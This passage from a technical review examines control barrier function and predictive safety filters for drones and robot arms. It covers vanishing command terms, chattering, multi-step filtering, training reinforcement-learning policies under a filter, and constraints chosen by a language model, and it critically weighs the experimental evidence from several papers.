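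After each flight, the team checked calibration by counting how many predictions had fallen within the expected range. This is reasonable for an experiment, but to certify a product, a manufacturer would need the evidence before operation, including for states the robot had not yet visited. The proof shows that the filter's command is probably safe if its assumptions hold. Showing that the whole machine is safe would also require accounting for sensor failures and software errors, which the proof leaves out.

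### When the command drops out of the condition

A filter can influence safety only through the term $L_g h(x)\,u$. If $L_g h$ is zero at some state, the command $u$ disappears from the safety condition there, and the filter cannot restrict it. The relative degree is the number of times $h$ must be differentiated before the command appears, and the standard filter requires it to be one everywhere.

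As an illustration, take a cart with position $p$, velocity $v$ and acceleration $u$, and let $h = 1 - p^2 - v^2$. Then

$$\dot h = -2pv - 2vu.$$

Suppose the cart stands still at $p = 0.99$, just inside the boundary, and the policy outputs $u = 10$. Since $v = 0$, $\dot h$ is zero for every command, so the condition holds and the filter passes $u = 10$ unchanged. If the computer holds this command for 0.1 seconds, the cart reaches $p = 1.04$ and $v = 1$, where $h \approx -1.08$.

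A filter that updated continuously would have intervened almost immediately. With $\alpha(h) = h$, the condition rules out any forward acceleration at $v = 0.01$, a speed the cart reaches after a thousandth of a second. The failure comes from a vanishing term combined with a delay between updates.

Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations*, showed the same failure in simulation and on a real drone. In simulation, the filter updated a thousand times a second and the policy's command was a constant −0.1. Near the states where $L_g h = 0$, the filtered command switched rapidly between −3.20 and 2.04, a behavior called chattering, and the system left its safe set. On the real drone, a Crazyflie, with updates only every 0.167 seconds, the thrust correction swung between −14% and +37% of the drone's weight, and it also left the safe set.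 Brunke and colleagues tested three fixes.

| Fix | What it requires | Result on the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the command towards a backup policy as $L_g h$ approaches zero | A backup policy already known to be safe | Chattering fell to between −0.16% and +2% of the weight; no violation |
| Rotate or shift the safe set so that $L_g h$ vanishes only where the original policy is safe | Knowledge of the policy, and a fresh check that the new set is valid | No chattering or violation |
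| Replace the ellipse with a polygon whose sides all keep the command in the condition | Giving up a large part of the safe set | No chattering; minor violations of the polygon, none of the ellipse |

The backup policy is the most practical fix for complicated robots, because engineers do not have to find the problem states in advance. But the robot can get stuck if the policy never moves it away from those states. Rotating the ellipse puts part of it outside the original, so a robot can stay inside the new set and still break the original constraint.

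The team's earlier experiments, with a pendulum in 2022 and a drone in 2023, both used elliptical safe sets of this kind. In the 2023 flight, the filter without neural networks failed, which the team presented as evidence in favor of learning the model's error. The vanishing command term may have caused part of that failure, rather than the model's error.

### Several barrier functions instead of one

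The cart's problem arises with any smooth $h$ on a bounded safe set, not only with ellipses. Such an $h$ has a peak inside the set, where its gradient is zero and no command affects $\dot h$. If a motor always pushes the state in the same direction, the boundary also has points where the command doesn't affect $\dot h$, because a closed surface is parallel to any given direction somewhere. In *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions*, Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2024) extended an earlier proof by Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortés to show that such points exist on every level of $h$ between the boundary and the peak. They also showed that the filter can become inactive before $L_g h$ reaches zero, when $L_g h$ is too small for any possible command to violate the condition.

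Their remedy is to enforce two or more barrier functions at once, chosen so that the command always appears in at least one of their conditions. In a simulation using the cart's dynamics, they replaced the original safe set, an ellipse in which speed never exceeded 0.71, with the overlap of two larger ellipses centred at speeds of about −1.27 and 1.33. The command drops out of each condition only at the speed where that ellipse is centred, and the cart never reaches either speed inside the safe set. The two functions limit acceleration in opposite directions.

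Brunke and colleagues also calculated how often such a filter must update. Between updates, the state can drift by at most $\frac{\bar f+\bar g\bar u}{L}(e^{L\Delta t}-1)$. Keeping this below a tolerable drift $e_{\max}$ requires

$$\Delta t \le \frac{1}{L}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{L\,e_{\max}}{\bar f+\bar g\,\bar u}\right).$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the time between updates, $\bar f + \bar g\bar u$ bounds how fast the state can change, and $L$ measures how strongly that rate depends on the state. Shrinking the safe set by a small margin increases $e_{\max}$. For the cart in the illustration, with commands of up to 10, $L$ is 1 and the fastest rate is 11. A tolerable drift of 0.1 would then require an update about every nine milliseconds.

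The simulation ran at 10,000 updates a second, with commands limited to between −2 and 2. The single barrier function still led to chattering and safety violations, but the pair prevented both. At a more realistic 100 updates a second, the margins required for the guarantee became so large that the quadratic program had no solution. The pair still worked well without the margins, but the guarantee no longer applied. On a real quadrotor at 60 updates a second, the single function again led to oscillation and violations, while the pair kept the drone safe. These results are good evidence that the pair helps in practice, but the proof does not cover the update rates at which most robots run.

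The safety theorem in *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) supports the diagnosis. It covers barrier functions of any relative degree, provided the relative degree is the same throughout the safe set and every state there has a command that satisfies the condition. The cart's $h$ fails the first requirement at $v=0$. The function for a single wall, $h = 1-p$, meets it because the command always appears after two differentiations. The set behind one wall is unbounded, so this example does not contradict the result for bounded sets.

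*When are safety filters safe?* is about a further condition, called minimum phase. Roughly, it requires that motion not reflected in $h$ stays stable while the filter controls $h$. This is relevant to the 60-hertz quadrotor test, where the barrier functions depended only on height and vertical speed, so they placed no limit on the drone's pitch or sideways motion. The pitch command did not appear in either barrier condition.

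In their next paper, *Addressing Relative Degree Issues in Control Barrier Function Synthesis*, Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a relative degree of one requires only one of the robot's commands to appear in the condition. The filter leaves any command that does not appear unrestricted, so they required every command to appear at every state.

To achieve this, they first chose a gradient that has a nonzero component along every command, and then looked for an $h$ that has this gradient and is zero on its section of the boundary. Designers usually choose $h$ first and then check its gradient. For a robot confined between $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$, the usual choice $(x-x_{\min})(x_{\max}-x)$ has zero gradient halfway between them. Using two linear functions, one for each end, avoids this. For more complicated shapes, the team used physics-informed neural networks, which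 are trained to match required derivatives as well as required values. Each network covers one section of the boundary, so together they can follow curved and even dented safe sets that a polygon would cut parts off. Where the boundary runs parallel to the direction of a command, the designer still has to trim the set slightly.

In simulation, ten networks represented a dented safe set for a drone moving vertically. The drone stayed inside the set with the networks but left it with a single barrier function. In a real flight at 70 updates a second, eight networks covered an elliptical set and removed the chattering that a single function caused. Both tests involved only height and vertical speed, and neither compared the networks with the simpler pair of ellipses from 2024. The design rules apply to the gradient that the networks learn to imitate, but training reduces only their average error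 at sampled states, so the learned gradient could still vanish between samples.

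## Experiments with learned policies and robot arms

Chattering also affects predictive safety filters, which Brunke studied with Federico Pizarro Bejarano. The standard version keeps only the first command of its plan close to the policy's and does not account for the size of later corrections. A policy that steers toward a limit can therefore bring the robot very close to it before the filter pushes the robot back hard, and the policy then steers toward the limit again.

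### Corrections over several steps

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, made the filter minimise its corrections over the next $M$ steps:

$$\min_{u_0,u_1,\dots}\; \sum_{j=0}^{M-1} w(j)\,\|\pi(x_j)-u_j\|^2 .$$

Here $u_j$ is the filter's planned command and $\pi(x_j)$ is the command the policy would give in the predicted state $x_j$. The weight $w(j)=0.85^j$ makes later corrections count for less. Setting $M=1$ gives the standard filter. The constraints stay the same, so the safety proof of the underlying model predictive control (MPC) still applies. To predict $\pi(x_j)$, the filter runs the policy on its model of the robot, which works for a neural network but not for a human operator.

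In the hardware test, a Crazyflie drone was given a path that swung 1.5 metres to either side, but the filter had to keep it within 0.75 metres. The drone flew five times with each filter.

| Filter | Rate of change of commands (m/s) | Largest correction (m) | Corrections in 497 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 30.26 | 0.46 | 76 |
| One step, with a penalty for changing commands | 15.86 | 0.44 | 299 |
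| Ten steps | 6.18 | 0.30 | 194 |

The ten-step filter reduced the oscillation near the limit from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres. It intervened more often but more gently. In simulation, it needed about 60% more computing time than the one-step filter. The penalty in the second row, which comes from the race-car filter of Tearle and colleagues, smooths commands even when they are safe.

The drone used a classical linear controller. The evidence with learned policies comes from a simulated cart-pole, where the multi-step filter cut the rate of change of the commands by up to 73%. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested only starting states from which the one-step filter had kept the cart-pole safe, so the simulations show smoother control but not whether the multi-step filter can keep the cart-pole safe when the one-step filter fails.

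### Training with the filter on

A policy trained without a filter has no experience of the filter's corrections, and may perform badly once an engineer adds one. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, made three changes to reinforcement learning. The filter corrects every command during practice. Each practice run starts in a state from which the filter can find a safe plan. The policy also loses reward for needing correction:

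$$r^{\alpha} = r - \alpha\,\|u_{\text{policy}}-u_{\text{safe}}\|^2 ,$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty.

A simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight slightly larger than the space it was allowed to use. The team trained each version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) five times and tested it from 100 starting states with the filter on. Out of a possible 250, PPO with all three changes and $\alpha=1$ scored 214.1, the best version with an ordinary penalty for violations scored 210.3, and plain PPO scored 200.2. The standard deviations were around 14 points or more, so the gap between the top two is small. The difference was much larger during training, when the drone broke a constraint in 0.22% of steps with the changes and in 67% to 83% without them.

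To reach a score of 200, the fastest-learning version without the filter needed 1.8 times as many practice steps as the fastest with it. However, each step with the filter took five times as long to compute, so training without it would still have reached 200 in less time. Needing fewer steps matters more on a real robot, where practice is slow and crashes are expensive.

The policy can also come to depend on the filter. Without it, the score of the $\alpha=1$ policy fell from 214.1 to 31.2. A stronger penalty, $\alpha=10$, kept the average score at 210.7 with or without the filter, but the drone still violated constraints when the filter was off.

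The team trained the policies in simulation and flew each one five times on a real drone. With $\alpha=1$, the drone scored 316.1, compared with 311.7 for PPO with a violation penalty, but its commands changed 39% more sharply. With $\alpha=10$, its commands were almost as smooth as those of PPO with the penalty, but its score fell to 305.5. The reported 20% improvement in score is relative to plain PPO.

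The safety guarantee was also weaker in practice than in theory. The filter used soft constraints, and for the real drone it assumed a maximum model error of 0.0515, although the largest measured error was 0.1267. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) later supported the general approach by proving that training under a sufficiently permissive filter does not lower the performance a policy eventually reaches.

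### From a cup of water to a constraint

Brunke also worked on *Swarm-GPT* (Jiao, Patel and colleagues, 2023), an early system that combined a language model with a safe planner. GPT-3.5 wrote dances for drones, and the planner removed the collisions. In simulation, 21 of 97 dances were collision-free without the planner, and all 97 were with it. A later version, *SwarmGPT* (2024), flew up to 20 real drones.

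In that system, the planner could correct the language model's mistakes. Brunke's next project used a language model to choose the safety constraints, where mistakes are harder to catch. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) presents a safety filter for semantic constraints, which depend on what objects are. In the main example, a robot arm carries a cup of water across a table with a laptop on it. A filter that only prevents collisions would let the cup pass over the laptop, because the space above it is empty.

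The system first builds a labelled 3D map from 50 to 200 pictures that record colour and depth. Image-recognition software separates the objects in each picture, and the system merges the views into one cloud of points per object. It then gives each cloud the best-fitting label, such as "laptop", from a fixed list of categories.

Next, the system queries GPT-4o about which situations are unsafe. Each query covers one object and one of 12 spatial relationships, such as "above", "under" or "around". For example, one query is whether a cup of water may be above the laptop. The system repeats each query and takes the majority answer. Other queries cover whether the arm should be cautious near the laptop and whether it may rotate the cup. For the cup, GPT-4o's output classifies "above the laptop" as unsafe, calls for caution near the laptop, and rules out rotating the cup freely.

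The first answer becomes a spatial constraint. The system copies the laptop's points upward to beyond the arm's reach and fits a superquadric around both sets. A superquadric is a shape with five size and form parameters that can approximate boxes, cylinders and ellipsoids. The result is a column standing on the laptop, described by

$$g(x,y,z)=\left(\left|\tfrac{x}{a_x}\right|^{2/\epsilon_2}+\left|\tfrac{y}{a_y}\right|^{2/\epsilon_2}\right)^{\epsilon_2/\epsilon_1}+\left|\tfrac{z}{a_z}\right|^{2/\epsilon_1}.$$

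Here $x$, $y$ and $z$ give the gripper's position relative to the column's centre, the three $a$ values set the column's size, and the two $\epsilon$ values set how box-like it is. The function $g$ is below 1 inside the column and above 1 outside, so $h=g-1$ can serve as a control barrier function (CBF).

The second answer changes how fast the gripper may approach. In one demonstration, the ordinary setting was $\alpha(h)=h^2$ and the cautious one $\alpha(h)=h^2/4$. At $h=0.2$, $h$ may then fall at a rate of 0.01 per second instead of 0.04. The third answer adds a penalty for turning the cup. The filter combines all three:

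$$u_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_u \|u-u_{\text{req}}\|^2 + w^{\top}L(q,u) \quad\text{such that}\quad \dot h_i(q,u)\ge-\alpha_i(h_i(q))\ \text{ for every } i .$$

The command $u$ sets the speeds of the arm's seven joints, and $q$ contains their angles. $L$ measures how far and how fast the cup turns, and the weight $w$ on $L$ is zero for an object that may turn freely. Besides the column, the conditions cover collisions with objects, collisions of the arm with itself, and joint limits. In a scene with 17 objects, Brunke and colleagues showed the arm carrying a dry sponge over the laptop, then carrying the cup slowly around the laptop.

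### Trials on the Franka arm

A non-expert operated a Franka FR3 arm by remote control in three scenes. The team recorded 40 trajectories per method, five for each of eight combinations of scene and held object. With the cup in the laptop scene, the arm violated a constraint in 59% of time steps without a filter and 42% with a collision-only filter. With the semantic filter, it violated no constraints in any of the 40 trajectories.

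That zero shows that the filter enforced the constraints the system had generated. Brunke and colleagues separately tested whether GPT-4o had chosen the right constraints, using a set of more than 50 correct ones. Asking one question at a time found 99% of them, compared with 78% for a single long question, but only 60% of the constraints it produced were correct, so about two in five restricted the arm needlessly. The team had adjusted the wording of the questions until the answers were accurate enough on this test set, so accuracy may be lower in an unfamiliar home.

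The team also applied the filter to diffusion policies, which learn from human demonstrations and gradually turn random noise into a sequence of actions. They ran five transport tasks in a real kitchen, five times each. The filter kept the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised spray can on a stove. In this comparison, the team measured the barrier functions but not how often the policies finished their tasks. They measured task speed only in a bottle-moving study with human operators, who completed 132 transports an hour with the filter and 120 without it, and broke constraints 0% and 5% of the time, respectively.

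The mathematical guarantee covers only the last step. A gripper that starts outside the column stays outside, provided the joints follow their speed commands and the filter updates fast enough. The column's position and label depend on the cameras, a part of the problem the 2022 survey had left out. There is a column only if GPT-4o gives the right answer, and it will be in the wrong place if someone moves the laptop. The filter only penalises rotation, so it does not guarantee that the cup stays upright. In the trials, the arm's median turning speed was 75% lower with the cup than with the sponge.

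Brunke and colleagues believed their work was the first to combine semantics and robot control with formal safety guarantees. But in an earlier 2024 paper, listed on the lab's project page *Semantic Control for Robotics*, Jingxing Qian, Zhou and others had already fed information about objects into a CBF for a mobile robot. Using a language model to choose constraints for an arm is more clearly new.

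### Replacing the superquadric function with distance

The function $g$ can cause numerical problems because $h$ and its gradient grow very quickly with distance from the shape's centre. For a box-like shape with both $\epsilon$ values at 0.2, the exponent $2/\epsilon$ is 10. If the shape extends 10 centimetres from its centre, $h$ is 1,023 at a distance of 20 centimetres from the centre and about 10 billion at one metre. The filter's optimisation then combines very large numbers with ordinary ones, and the solver may fail to find a safe command. Brunke's earlier filters had the opposite problem, failing where a gradient vanished.

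Zhao, Brunke and colleagues (2026), in *SQ-CBF*, used the true distance between two shapes instead. Haocheng Zhao and Brunke are equal first authors. Their barrier function is $h=d-\epsilon$, where $d$ is the shortest gap between a part of the arm and an obstacle, and $\epsilon$ is now a safety margin. If $n$ is the unit vector from the obstacle's nearest point to the arm's, and $v_{\text{arm}}$ and $v_{\text{obs}}$ are the velocities of the two bodies at those points, then

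$$\dot d = n^{\top}(v_{\text{arm}}-v_{\text{obs}}).$$

As the bodies move, the nearest points also slide along the surfaces. This sliding is perpendicular to $n$ and drops out of the equation, so the filter does not need to compute how the surfaces curve.

No general formula gives the distance between two superquadrics, so the team approximated each surface with a many-sided solid built from a 200-by-200 grid of points. A standard algorithm quickly finds the distance between two such solids. The solids lie just inside the true shapes, so the computed distance is slightly too large. To compensate, the team added 0.84 millimetres to a 10-millimetre margin. They based the added amount on the largest errors they found in sampled positions, not on the more cautious bound they had proved.

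They also compared four ways of modelling the arm's shape.

| Model | Pieces | Share of the arm covered | Excess volume, relative to the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres | 21 | 59% | 3% |
| Cylinders and boxes | 15 | 99% | 45% |
| Superquadrics | 15 | 97% | 29% |
| Manufacturer's model | 17 | 97% | 2% |

The manufacturer's model fits best, but it contains concave shapes, which can make the distance gradient jump. Superquadrics enclose less empty space than the same number of cylinders and boxes. About 3% of the arm still lies outside them, so a guarantee for the superquadric model doesn't fully cover the arm.

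In a simulated task, an operator lowered the gripper into a basket that narrowed with each configuration, finally leaving five millimetres on each side. The team ran ten trials per configuration with the filter and ten without. The arm never hit the basket with the filter but often did without it in the narrow configurations. The filter also cut the average completion time by 47.5%, because operators no longer had to keep stopping to adjust the gripper. Completion was 26.8% faster than with a filter using cylinders and boxes.

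A non-expert operator used the real arm to hand over an object in a tight space and to move an object across a cluttered table. Each method had ten trials per task.

| Filter | Handover successes | Table successes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| DCOL, an existing filter based on scaling shapes until they touch | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| True distance | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The filter's advantage over DCOL is convincing in the handover task but could be chance in the table task. Ten successes in a row are limited evidence of reliability, since a filter that succeeded 75% of the time would achieve that in about one in 18 sets of ten trials. The team had complete models of the objects and used the camera only to locate them, so perception was easier than in the semantic trials. They also demonstrated the filter with moving obstacles, which they tracked with a motion-capture system.

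The comparison cites the 2025 semantic filter as the source of the old superquadric function, but the program it tested differs from that filter. Zhao and colleagues needed 57 milliseconds to evaluate the function for one pair of shapes, which was too slow for live control. They therefore replayed successful runs of the new filter and checked whether the old function would have given a solution. It would have given none in 27% of instances in the handover task and 52% in the table task. The semantic filter had run live at 45 updates a second, or one every 22 milliseconds, and for semantic constraints it only had to evaluate $g$ at the gripper's position. The replay is good evidence against using the old function between whole shapes, but it does not show that the 2025 filter failed in its own trials.

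### Braking on the path and judging context on the move

CBF filters can push an arm off its planned path. This is a particular problem for diffusion policies, which may then end up in situations that their demonstrations did not cover. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues proposed a filter called PACS that keeps the arm on its path and only slows or stops it. At each step, PACS calculates everywhere a moving person or object could reach and checks that the arm can still stop safely. Schoellig is a co-author, but Brunke is not.

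The paper reports task success up to 68% better with PACS than with CBFs. This is a difference in percentage points, between averages of 72% for PACS and 4% for the CBF filter over three simulated tasks. PACS was allowed gentle contact in that comparison, while the CBF filter had to follow a stricter rule. PACS scored 69% under the stricter rule. On a real arm sorting blocks beside a person, with no contact allowed, PACS succeeded in 24 of 30 trials and the CBF filter in 13.

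The CBF filter in these tests was a collision-avoidance method by Singletary and colleagues, not Brunke's semantic filter. The tests also used moving obstacles, while the semantic filter was built for static scenes. Römer and colleagues leave static obstacles to future work. An arm that could only brake would stay stopped at the edge of the laptop's column, whereas Brunke's filter can guide the cup around it. The objection from Römer and colleagues still matters for the kitchen trials, because Brunke and colleagues did not show whether the filtered policies completed their tasks.

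In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) criticise semantic filters for relying on context supplied in advance. They group Brunke's filter with methods that depend on a user's description of the scene. This is only partly fair, since the filter can use such a description but gets its list of objects from cameras. In their own system, CORE, a model that interprets images keeps updating the safety rules as a mobile robot moves. For example, it can treat a line of traffic cones as a barrier.

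In 60 simulated runs, CORE behaved correctly in 57, while a cut-down version that wrote its rules before entering the building did so in 33. In the 30 runs where the robot was heading into danger, CORE behaved correctly in 28 and the cut-down version in 5. The cut-down version had not seen the building, so it had less information than Brunke's filter, which maps the scene before choosing constraints. The test supports updating rules during operation, but it does not measure how Brunke's filter would perform.

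CORE also depends on how quickly and accurately its model processes images. The model takes about four seconds per image, and CORE sometimes failed because the model recognised a hazard too late. Ravichandran and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of journeys will be safe, provided their estimate of how often the model detects hazards is correct. On a real four-legged robot, CORE behaved correctly in 26 of 30 runs, and most of the failures came from misplaced or misidentified objects.
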